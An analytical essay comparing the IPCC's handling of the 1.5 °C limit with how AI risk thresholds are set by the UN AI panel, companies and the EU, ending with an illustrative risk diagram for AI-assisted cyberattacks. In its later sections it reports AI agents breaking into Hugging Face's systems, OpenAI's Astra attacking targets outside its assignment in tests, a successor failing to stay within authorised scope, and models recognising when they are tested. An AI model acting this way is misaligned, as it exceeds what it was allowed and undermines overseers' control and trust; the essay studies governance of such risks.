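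A politically chosen limit can also appear to have scientific authority because scientists have assessed it. Climate Analytics (2018), a research institute that advises small island states, presented the report as the scientific assessment that supports their call for a limit of 1.5 °C. The report supports the claim that islands would suffer less at 1.5 °C than at 2 °C. A reader could easily take this as evidence that other countries should pay to hold warming to 1.5 °C, which the report cannot show.

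Campaigners and politicians turned a 45% cut by 2030 into "twelve years to save the planet", as though the climate were safe until then and lost afterwards. In 2019 Shinichiro Asayama, Mike Hulme and three colleagues called this kind of deadline dangerous and wanted the IPCC to challenge it openly. They were right that the report contains no such threshold. But the IPCC had combined a date, a percentage and a limit in its summary, which is the form most useful to a minister and also the easiest to turn into a slogan. The experts in the dialogue had tried to end the use of 2 °C as a guardrail, but many people then treated 1.5 °C as one.

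### Welcoming or noting

Governments had asked for the report, but they disagreed over how to receive it at the December 2018 climate conference in Katowice, Poland. Most wanted to "welcome" it, while the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. Delegates could not reach consensus on either word, so the conference eventually welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited governments to use it.

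All four objectors belonged to the panel that had accepted the report two months earlier, although the United States had said then that acceptance did not mean endorsing the findings. In Katowice they could object without showing that any finding was wrong. Welcoming the report would have given the 2030 and 2050 figures more weight in later negotiations over emission cuts, so the dispute was about policy, although it was nominally over a scientific document. Governments can still refuse to accept the consequences of a value judgment they have already made, even when a clear division of labour has settled who makes it.

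### After the limit

2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5 °C warmer than pre-industrial times. One such year does not mean the world has missed the Paris goal, which refers to the long-term average. But the UN Environment Programme wrote in November 2025 that this average was very likely to pass 1.5 °C within the next decade.

*Science and policy characteristics of the Paris Agreement temperature goal* (Schleussner, Rogelj and colleagues, 2016) had already found that most of the available low-emission scenarios passed 1.5 °C at least temporarily. Exceeding a limit and later coming back below it is called *overshoot*. To come back, people would have to take more carbon dioxide out of the air than they put in. The IPCC estimates that 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide cause about 0.45 °C of warming, so reversing a tenth of a degree would mean removing about 220 billion tonnes,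 or more than five years of emissions at the 2018 rate.

In 2015, Knutti and colleagues pointed out that nobody had settled whether a temperature target is a threshold the world must never cross or a level to reach eventually. The difference matters because cooling the planet again would not undo all the damage. Extinct species would not return, and Knutti and colleagues note that the Greenland ice sheet, once lost, might regrow only in a climate colder than today's. If the target is a final level, two futures that end the century at 1.5 °C could both count as successes, even if one peaked at 1.6 °C and the other at 1.9 °C. Far more coral would die in the hotter one.

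In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, issued a unanimous, non-binding advisory opinion on states' climate obligations, which the General Assembly had requested after a campaign led by the island state of Vanuatu. The judges treated 1.5 °C as the primary temperature goal that the parties to the Paris Agreement had agreed on. Because the treaty's wording puts "well below 2 °C" first, they relied on later decisions in which governments had committed themselves more firmly to 1.5 °C. They also treated the IPCC's reports as the best available science. By their reasoning, 1.5 °C has its legal status because governments agreed on it, with scientific advice, and it would keep that status even if researchers found nothing special about the climate at that temperature.

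For the Seventh Assessment Report, governments have given Working Group I a chapter on how the Earth system responds as temperatures stabilise, including on overshoot pathways. The chapter can compare overshoots of different sizes and durations, much as the 2018 report compared 1.5 °C with 2 °C. Unlike that report, it has no agreed limit to start from, because governments have not said how far above 1.5 °C, or for how long, would be too much.

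## Who now decides which AI risks are unacceptable

Governments have a number to argue about for global warming, 1.5 °C, though they have not settled how far above it is too far. They have not agreed on any such limit for artificial intelligence. Two international groups of experts assess the risks of the most capable AI systems, but both leave it to others to judge which risks are acceptable. The companies that build the systems currently make most of those judgments.

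### Two assessments without recommendations

The older assessment is the International AI Safety Report. According to the UK government (2025), Britain commissioned the report from the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio when it hosted the AI Safety Summit, and agreed to run the secretariat until the report has a permanent international home. Around a hundred experts contributed to each of the two full editions, published in January 2025 and February 2026. Both editions summarised the evidence on what AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and how well safeguards work, but did not recommend policies. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that "the ball is in policymakers' hands".

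Governments created the newer assessor, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel), in August 2025 through the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). They asked it for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report" a year, wording that almost exactly matches the IPCC's formula. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, so he leads both assessments.

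The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. Its procedures differ considerably from the IPCC's:

| | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main report | Every six to seven years | Every year |
| Who chooses the experts | Elected officers of each working group | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Governments' control of the text | Line-by-line approval of the summary | None stated; the panel claims full discretion |
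| Rules of procedure | Set by member governments | Left open by the resolution |

Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains some of these differences in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel so they could give it administrative guidance. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution.

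They also limited the panel to non-military matters, so its members did not assess lethal autonomous weapons or the military side of chemical and biological misuse. Some of the AI uses that people are most likely to call unacceptable are outside the remit of the only standing UN body that regularly assesses AI.

### Where the UN panel comes close to a verdict

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) mostly kept to its mandate in its preliminary report. It described an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers can either act on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late, but it did not say which mistake would be worse. On biological weapons, it reported that AI is lowering the expertise a private actor would need, and that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

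A few passages go further. The report's section on AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human supervision, ends with a call for better oversight, liability rules and incident reporting, so that society does "not build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". Taken literally, this would be an extremely strict rule, because it mentions no probability and so would exclude even a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. The members probably meant something looser, but they did imply that some risks are unacceptable.

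Some of their other statements are prescriptive by the IPCC's standard. They wrote that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, and called for governance to shift from moderating individual pieces of content to regulating the systems that target and amplify it. They also described a UN platform as a "promising option" for regular talks between governments, scientists and AI developers, a policy suggestion that might be expected from a UN body.

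The best-known judgment associated with the report appeared in a press release that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued on 1 July, not in the report itself. In the release, Ressa said that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" are "too high". Calling a risk too high requires comparing it with something, such as the benefits of AI or the cost of making it safer, and the panel's 40 members did not publish such a comparison. But because Ressa spoke as co-chair in the panel's own announcement, a reader could easily mistake her view for a finding.

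Bengio's statement in the same press release stays closer to the evidence. He said that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Researchers can check whether such a guarantee exists, but whether to demand one is a value judgment. (The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). He does not belong to the panel, and the ban on prescription does not apply to him.)

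Reporters at the launch pressed the co-chairs on why they made no recommendations. According to an unofficial, machine-made United Nations transcript, an Agence France-Presse correspondent said that 30 years ago the IPCC had also concentrated on describing the science "and it didn't work", and that many of its experts had since started telling governments what to do. Bengio answered that truth and preferences are different kinds of thing, and that mixing them distorts the truth. He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example. Ressa admitted that declining to make recommendations might "sound like a cop-out", but said it made the report usable in "Washington and Beijing and Manila".

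She added that the prescribing would happen the following week in Geneva, where governments were to meet for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. However, the UN General Assembly gave the dialogue at most two days a year and asked its co-chairs only for a summary. Governments are to negotiate "common understandings" on priorities around the second dialogue, in 2027. The dialogue is a weak counterpart to the conference that interprets Article 2, because it has no treaty to apply and cannot adopt a limit.

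The panel was more careful in its first thematic brief, released in September 2026. That summer, AI agents under test at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable. The brief's definition is that people have lost control of an autonomous AI system once they can no longer "reliably" steer it, limit what it does or shut it down. Deciding how reliable that control must be is the same kind of question as deciding how certain to be about an ice sheet.

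Panel members also gave their own views that day. *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, in The Straits Times, quotes Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, as saying that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa objected to treating AI risk as either existential or unimportant, although in July she had called the risks to "our species" too high. Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolations.

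### Whether the UN panel is independent

The most detailed criticism appeared a week after the preliminary report. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) asked how anyone could verify that the panel is free from the influence of industry and governments. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund pay for the panel, but it has not published the amounts, the conditions or its members' interests. The General Assembly's resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest but doesn't require anyone to publish them. According to Oweke, four of the panel's 40 members have their main job at a large American technology company.

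Tucker and colleagues state that this is not evidence of capture. They note that the IPCC keeps its authors' individual disclosures confidential, though a standing committee reviews them. They want the UN panel to publish each member's interests because the panel warned in its own report about the risks of concentrated power.

Their second complaint is that the panel smoothed over disagreement. Governments asked it to document both consensus and disagreement, but the preliminary report has only a general disclaimer that no member is expected to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous". A government that reads a sentence about loss of control can't tell whether 39 members supported it or 25. The IPCC's confidence scale would show how far the underlying studies agree, though not how many members supported the sentence.

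Agreement among 40 people can hide a tail risk, which matters when judging whether a risk is acceptable. At the launch, Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on" and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Her description closely resembles the complaint that consensus reports err on the side of least drama. If some members thought a catastrophe much more likely than others did, governments would benefit from knowing both views.

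Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel criticises developers for testing their own systems but relies on benchmark scores that developers helped to produce. This is a fair point, although one of their examples, the doubling time for the length of tasks that AI can complete, comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator. Their claim that the report neglects everyday harms in favour of catastrophic ones is less convincing, because two of the report's seven domains cover human rights, culture and children, and it discusses deepfakes, chatbots linked to suicides, and languages that AI handles poorly.

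They proposed that the panel publish its method for reaching conclusions and records of its deliberations, and use calibrated language about confidence to show disagreements. They also proposed that member states and the UN secretariat manage conflicts of interest through a standing committee, pool the panel's funding so that no single donor can influence a particular report, and separate the panel's scientific work from the UN office that houses its secretariat. That office has its own policy mandate, and Oweke reports that governments had not wanted to give it the job.

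The panel seems not to have answered the article directly. Ressa's remark about the minimum was not a reply, since it came a week before the article. The September brief separates what the Hugging Face incident showed from what might happen later, which helps make uncertainty visible but does not solve the problem of undisclosed interests.

### Thresholds that companies choose

Neither assessment sets an *intolerable risk threshold*, a stated level of AI capability or risk beyond which development or deployment should not go ahead without further safeguards. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, took on that task at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they chose them. They also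 promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

The commitments are voluntary. Under them, companies should take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate, but the companies decide. At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union declared that they themselves would work on thresholds for severe risk. Two years later, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that thresholds "remain defined by the developers", without standardised evaluation or external verification.

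A company can also change what happens when it reaches a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since a pause by one company could give the lead to a less careful one. But the pledge had set out which risks Anthropic would refuse to take, and the company needed no outside approval to change it.

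The European Union goes furthest towards making such choices a public matter. In its AI Act, legislators banned some uses of AI outright, such as certain forms of social scoring, so elected politicians decided that those were unacceptable. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act instead requires companies to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". A code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply:

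1. The company identifies systemic risks, including help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.
2. For each risk, it defines measurable tiers, normally based on what the model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level.
3. It explains which tiers it considers acceptable, and adds a safety margin for uncertainty.
4. It goes ahead only if it judges all the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.

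The code sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, so two companies could follow all four steps and accept very different chances of the same disaster. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the code is tied to a law. Companies that sign it send their frameworks and reports on their models to the EU's AI Office. Each company judges first whether its risks are acceptable, but the European Commission can disagree, and the Act lets it demand further measures, restrict a model or impose fines.

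### GPT-6 Astra crosses a threshold

OpenAI declared that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached one of the company's own thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability also requires them during development. A model reaches Critical for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

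The framework is meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition gives the size of the harm but no probability that would be low enough to accept. In 2026, events unfolded as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI says it "cannot rule out" that Astra is at the Critical level, and pauses internal work on it that doesn't meet stronger controls |
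| 1 September | OpenAI names Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level, and limits the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing Astra to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days |
| 28 September | Britain's AI Security Institute, the renamed AI Safety Institute, reports its tests of a pre-release version |

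The threshold led OpenAI to interrupt some of its own work and to make the public version of Astra refuse advanced requests about cyberattacks. But the release still began two days after the announcement. The framework allows this, because a Critical rating calls for stronger safeguards and doesn't automatically ban release. Deciding whether the remaining risk was acceptable therefore mostly meant deciding whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI made that decision itself, after writing the threshold and judging that Astra had crossed it.

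The British institute's tests help show how much the safeguards have to achieve. According to The Next Web, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked to, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. The testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so the figure does not describe the product customers use. It was published more than three weeks after the release began, and the institute had no power to block the release.

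OpenAI has also decided against a release. Later that September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved a planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI made this decision itself, as it had the earlier one.

Governments can choose to intervene. In June 2026, as Tucker and colleagues recount, the US Department of Commerce used an export-control directive to make Anthropic disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide, then reversed the order after 18 days. A public authority decided that a risk was unacceptable, but it did so by executive discretion rather than through a statutory process. The order gave other companies no advance notice of what they were forbidden to build.

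### Proposals for limits from outside

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by Deepika Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, aims to help companies and governments set better thresholds. It recommends estimating the likelihood and severity of each harm, then stating which combinations are intolerable. It also recommends that developers measure how much a model adds to a risk compared with a suitable baseline, such as what someone could do without it. Finally, it calls for wide safety margins and thresholds that are "good, not perfect", because better data might arrive too late.

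Raman and colleagues' recommendations cover eight kinds of risk. These include weapons and cyberattacks, but also discrimination and socioeconomic disruption, which company frameworks often leave out. Those last two harms are spread across many people or fall mainly on particular groups, and they may never produce a single catastrophe. Raman and colleagues also wanted many stakeholders to help set the thresholds. A company can use their method to identify what it has to decide, but not to determine how much discrimination is equivalent to a given chance of a cyberattack.

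In the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never be allowed to do, with robust enforcement. Suggested examples include giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without human approval. Such a red line is easier to check than a level of risk, because nobody has to estimate a probability to know whether a government has given AI control of its nuclear weapons. Red lines are less useful for capabilities that improve gradually, because someone still has to choose the point at which to stop.

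Ressa announced the call at the UN, and Bengio signed it. Both were later appointed to a panel that is not allowed to recommend the kind of agreement they had called for. Scientists can properly argue for a limit under their own names, as some did for 1.5 °C, but the co-chairs' advocacy makes it more important to keep their opinions separate from the panel's findings.

### No Article 2 for AI

By late September 2026, 22 countries had declared that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Guterres noted a call to explore an international institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", but someone would first have to set those thresholds.

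The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI comes closest to a treaty obligation on unacceptable AI risk. It requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on AI uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each government makes this judgment for itself, and the convention sets no shared level of risk that all must prevent.

Article 2 of the UN climate convention doesn't define dangerous climate change, but it commits nearly every government to preventing it. The IPCC therefore informs a decision that governments have accepted responsibility for making. No treaty has an equivalent clause for AI. The UN panel on AI has a mandate to inform governments, but governments have not promised to decide which risks are unacceptable. Until they do, the companies whose systems are being assessed will set most thresholds.

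## Which parts of the IPCC's method carry over to AI

Experts could apply several parts of the IPCC's method to AI with small changes, even without a promise like Article 2. The burning embers diagram is the hardest to adapt because AI has no measure equivalent to global temperature.

### Parts that need little change

The IPCC's separation of evidence from judgments about acceptability carries over best. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which drew on limits from aviation, nuclear power and other industries, lists three trade-offs in setting an acceptable level of AI risk: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to deal with uncertainty about both. Testing an AI model cannot settle these questions.

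An older precedent than the IPCC is the scientific committee on radiation that the UN set up in 1955. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs et al., 2025) explains that the committee evaluates radiation risks, and that regulators such as the International Atomic Energy Agency use its findings to shape safety standards. The committee depends on those regulators to act on its findings, and AI has few such regulators.

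The IPCC's unranked categories of concern also carry over to AI. Distribution of impacts, aggregate impacts and singular events need only new examples. "Unique and threatened systems" could become things people cannot replace, such as a minority language or a working democracy. Someone who worries about discrimination in hiring and someone who worries about engineered pandemics have no agreed way to weigh one harm against the other, so experts have as little basis for combining AI risks into a single total as they do for climate risks.

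The distribution category may be especially important for AI. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that the people most vulnerable to AI risks are not those most responsible for addressing them. Atoll states are in the same position with climate change.

Assessors would have to explain their choice of categories. Tucker and colleagues complained that the UN panel on AI had not said how it ranked its topics. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, an essay in Tech Policy Press, adds that the panel's framing could be the only one available to countries without AI researchers of their own.

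AI risk assessment needs published severity criteria. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that developers' thresholds often rely on phrases like "meaningful uplift". This phrase refers to AI giving someone significant extra help, for instance with making a biological weapon, but two companies could interpret it very differently. A 2025 California law is more precise, covering risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Criteria for AI should probably treat irreversibility separately, as the IPCC did in 2007, because a developer cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

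Conditional findings can be useful even when numerical estimates are unreliable. Jackson and colleagues describe two risk models that give very different estimates of yearly damage, but in both, one safeguard reduces the damage more than another. An assessor could report that ranking to governments with more confidence than either estimate. The finding would have to state the AI system, safeguards and date it applies to, since a finding about last year's model may be wrong about this year's.

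### Experts with little to check against

IPCC experts could place some risk transitions by looking at past damage to coral reefs, but experts on AI catastrophes have no such record. Jackson and colleagues contrast these experts with insurers, who can check a model of flood risk against past floods. People who understand both AI and a field such as computer crime are also rare.

Participants in the workshop therefore discussed replacing some specialists with good general forecasters, or with language models instructed to answer as experts would. Language models are cheap, and some studies found their estimates close to people's. But AI systems would then be estimating how dangerous AI systems are, and more capable ones might recognise the purpose of the questions.

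The IPCC's protocol for expert elicitation is still worth copying. For AI, though, assessors should publish the spread of estimates as well as the agreed range, because the disagreement may be the most important finding. They can also test individual estimates against experiments. In an *uplift study*, for example, researchers give novices access to an AI model and measure how much better they do at a task such as hacking. Experts could predict the result beforehand and then compare their predictions with it.

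In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) proposes that the largest AI research conference build consensus using fixed terms for uncertainty, as the IPCC does, so that nobody has to force an agreement. The conference drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, so it could include far more researchers than a panel of 40. But it depends heavily on industry funding, a problem Bommasani thinks it could manage with its existing conflict-of-interest rules.

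### Government approval

Line-by-line approval has the greatest drawbacks of any part of the IPCC's method. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless recommends that the UN adopt something like it. The paper argues that officials who help to write a report are more likely to accept its findings, and build relationships they can use in later negotiations. Because such a process takes years, it also recommends a separate annual report on the most advanced systems, led by independent scientists. The UN panel instead reports on a broad subject every year and has no approval procedure.

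The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested a compromise in which an advisory council could change a report's wording by a two-thirds majority and add dissenting footnotes. Under that rule, a couple of delegations could not have cut the list of vulnerable regions from the IPCC's 2007 summary. But such a majority could rewrite a sentence that the scientists had got right, and the outvoted minority might include the countries where developers build the most capable systems.

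An annual report would work better if governments could add footnotes but not amend the text. They would have to put their objections on record and could not delay the text, but they would probably also feel less bound by it.

### An illustrative ember for AI-assisted cyberattack

In the following illustration, the values that take the place of temperatures are invented. Suppose governments ask a panel for a burning embers diagram of cyberattacks by people using AI or by AI agents themselves.

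The panel first chooses four bars to show side by side: harm to essential services such as hospitals, the distribution of harm between those who can afford good security and those who cannot, total harm worldwide, and singular events such as an attack that spreads through software used almost everywhere. The rest of the example deals with total harm.

The panel's vertical axis shows the length of the longest hacking task that the best widely available AI system completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. The panel assumes that the system has the safeguards its developer shipped and that defenders are as well prepared as they were in October 2026.

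Next come the levels of risk:

- *Moderate* means that investigators can attribute some real harm to AI with at least medium confidence. This copies the IPCC's current definition.
- *High* means at least a one-in-ten chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The amounts come from the California law.
- *Very high* means at least a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of an attack that kills thousands or does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is close to OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

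The experts then read the evidence and place the transitions:

| Change in risk | Task length (invented) | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetectable to moderate | 1–4 hours | Incident reports and developers' logs, including those from the Hugging Face break-in | Medium |
| Moderate to high | 20–60 hours | Uplift studies, simulated attacks, damage from past attacks | Low |
| High to very high | 200–1,000 hours | Almost entirely expert judgment | Very low |

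There is little evidence even for the first row. The Hugging Face break-in shows that AI agents can do real damage, but it doesn't show the task length at which this became possible. Jackson and colleagues also note that public lists of software vulnerabilities typically don't record AI's contribution.

For the middle row, the experts might break an attack into steps. Suppose it has five, and each succeeds half the time without AI. The whole attack then succeeds in 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of attempts. If AI raises each step's chance of success to 70%, the whole attack succeeds in 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of attempts. If AI also lets attackers try three times as often, there are about sixteen times as many successful attacks as without it. This estimate may still be too low. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so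 the experts' estimates for different steps are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

Value judgments enter at every stage:

| Step | Value judgment |
|---|---|
| Choose the bars | Which harms deserve one (spying on dissidents has none here) |
| Choose the axis | Whether difficult attacks matter more than large numbers of crude ones |
| Fix the safeguards | Whether to assess the product customers use or the model a thief could steal |
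| Define "moderate" | How much proof of AI's role to require |
| Define "high" and "very high" | Which losses are severe, and how rare they must be |
| Estimate the transitions | Whether a false alarm is worse than a missed warning |
| Publish a range | How much precision to trade for confidence |

Estimating the transitions is mostly research, but the definitions can matter more. OpenAI's definition requires at least a hundred times as much damage as the California law's. If the panel used OpenAI's amounts for "high", the red would start much further up the bar, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI. The California figures also treat 50 deaths and $1 billion as equally serious, which works out at $20 million a death. Legislators probably didn't mean to price a life, but if the panel used their figures, it would be adopting a comparison much like the one that caused the 1995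 dispute.

### No equivalent of global temperature

The IPCC can plot risk against global temperature because temperature links emissions, which governments can control, to many kinds of harm, and because a degree means the same thing in every report. People have suggested several measures for AI, but none has both properties.

*Training compute* is the number of operations a developer uses to train a model. Raman and colleagues describe it as the measure commonly used first to decide which models need closer oversight. It is convenient for regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, while a US executive order, since rescinded, used 10²⁶ for its main reporting rule.

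Training compute is a poor measure of harm. OpenAI's Astra poses very different risks with its cyber safeguards on and off, even though the compute used to train it is the same. Developers also keep getting more capability from the same amount of compute, so a fixed compute threshold will miss more dangerous models over time. The threshold is useful for choosing which models to examine, but not for much else.

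*Task length*, the measure in the illustration, is more closely related to harm because serious attacks take many steps. The evaluator METR estimates it mainly for software work. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates that GPT-4, a model from 2023, completes tasks of about 3.5 minutes half the time. By spring 2026, METR's estimate for the best model it had tested was at least 16 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer, so the bar in the illustration turns red at task lengths beyond what the best-known measure can reliably estimate.

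The speed of AI progress is also a problem. METR estimated in January that the length of tasks AI systems can complete had doubled about every three months since 2024, and Britain's AI Security Institute later estimated closer to four months. At either rate, AI systems would pass through the range from 20 to 60 hours in roughly half a year, and a panel could easily spend that long on one round of expert elicitation.

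A *capability index* combines scores from many tests. Its makers can add harder tests when models reach the top of the old ones, so it should last longer than any single test. But a model could raise its score by improving at mathematics without becoming more of a threat to a hospital. Jackson and colleagues also warn that individual tests can mix several abilities, and that models may recognise when someone is testing them. Some risk modellers ask experts to use scores from two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, to estimate the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, so the scores inform the experts' judgment but can't replace it.

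All three measure what an AI system can do or what went into it. Jackson and colleagues call capabilities a source of risk rather than a risk. In separate advice on AI risk tiers, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) wanted evaluators to consider who uses a system and in what setting. Putting estimated risk on the axis would avoid this problem, but the diagram would then plot risk against itself.

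According to Zommers and colleagues, the Fifth Assessment Report suggested that future "burning embers" diagrams should account for exposure, vulnerability and adaptation as well as temperature. An AI panel could draw each bar at least twice, with and without safeguards, and give both versions an expiry date. The diagram would lose the simplicity that made the original popular.

### Private, scarce and short-lived evidence

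The IPCC mostly assesses published research. An AI assessment that did only that would miss much of the best evidence, which Pouget and colleagues note that developers keep secret for commercial reasons. Unlike climate researchers, who can measure the temperature without an oil company's permission, AI researchers often need a developer's cooperation to study an unreleased model.

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop proposed sharing general findings widely and giving sensitive details only to trusted bodies. They cited NASA's aviation reporting system, which exists because companies hesitated to give safety data directly to regulators. They also wanted legal protection for people who disclose a danger before anyone has fixed it. These proposals are sensible, but restricting details conflicts with one of the IPCC's strengths, which is that outsiders can look up the studies behind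 a finding.

AI assessors also have to work faster than the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, which takes about three years per assessment. The UN panel on AI can publish short briefs between its annual reports, though the Council on Foreign Relations notes that these get less scientific scrutiny. Jackson and colleagues propose that experts update a risk model whenever something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable system, rather than on a fixed schedule. That suits AI better, provided somebody pays for a team that is always on call.

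Past cases are scarce, and researchers are also losing their basis for comparison. To measure how much AI adds to cybercrime, they need to know what criminals would achieve without it, and attacks made without AI will become rarer as it becomes part of ordinary hacking. Climate scientists have temperature records from 1850–1900, but nobody kept equally good records of cybercrime before AI.

Safeguards can change the risk within days. In the five-step example, suppose defenders learn to block the last step nine times out of ten. The attack then succeeds in 2.4% of attempts, a lower rate than before attackers had AI, even though the model is as capable as it was. A thief who copies the model and removes its safeguards could undo some of that reduction just as fast. Because the risk can change so quickly, findings go out of date, but governments also have a chance to reduce it quickly. They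 can't do that with carbon dioxide, because much of it stays in the air for centuries.

### Whether assessors should name a limit

People who compare AI assessment with the IPCC disagree about how close experts should come to setting a limit. The most cautious want experts to describe the evidence and wait for governments to choose one. Velasco and colleagues argue that separating assessment from regulation protects scientists' credibility and makes governments more willing to use their findings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, which is another reason to wait. An unelected panel also has no authority to decide how much risk other people should live with.

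Waiting for governments to decide which AI risks are unacceptable could fail because they may never decide. On climate, they took 23 years to get from Article 2 of the UN climate convention to a temperature goal, even though the convention already committed them to preventing dangerous climate change.

Others want experts to name red lines themselves. They can point to the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, which rest on the idea that some risks are intolerable whatever the benefits. They can also point to advice from the American standards agency NIST. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) quotes its guidance that where catastrophic risks are present, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until people can manage them. Even the IPCC had a broader mandate at first.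 In its 1988 instructions, which Bommasani quotes, the UN asked the panel for "recommendations" as well as a review.

This argument is strong when the harm could be irreversible and arrive within months. But governments wrote the weapons treaties, and NIST's advice doesn't specify how likely a catastrophe has to be before its risk counts as "present". Raman and colleagues want limits soon, but they declined to draw red lines for intolerable outcomes themselves. If an expert panel drew them, any government that disliked the lines would also have a reason to dismiss the evidence.

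Some critics reject the whole comparison. When the technology executives Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt proposed an IPCC for AI, spiked's *AI hysteria is out of control* (2023) replied that the IPCC was a "debate-ender", and that an AI version would amplify the most fearful voices and exclude the public from the debate. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* also doubts that the IPCC's reports are as authoritative as people suppose.

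The IPCC's record doesn't fit the claim about ending debate well. The IPCC declined to say what is dangerous and published its reviewers' objections, and governments went on arguing about limits for decades. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried about nearly the opposite, that governments and AI companies would press a similar body to play down risks. Still, the critics are right that experts can quietly settle political questions, for example by deciding which harms get a bar.

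Instead of waiting or drawing red lines, a panel could set out several possible limits and the consequences of each, as Edenhofer and Kowarsch proposed for climate policy. For the cyber example, it could compare halting general release at 20 hours, halting it at 60, and allowing release at any level with compulsory safeguards. For each option, it would estimate the chance of a billion-dollar attack and how much useful work defenders would lose, since they use the same systems to find and repair weaknesses.

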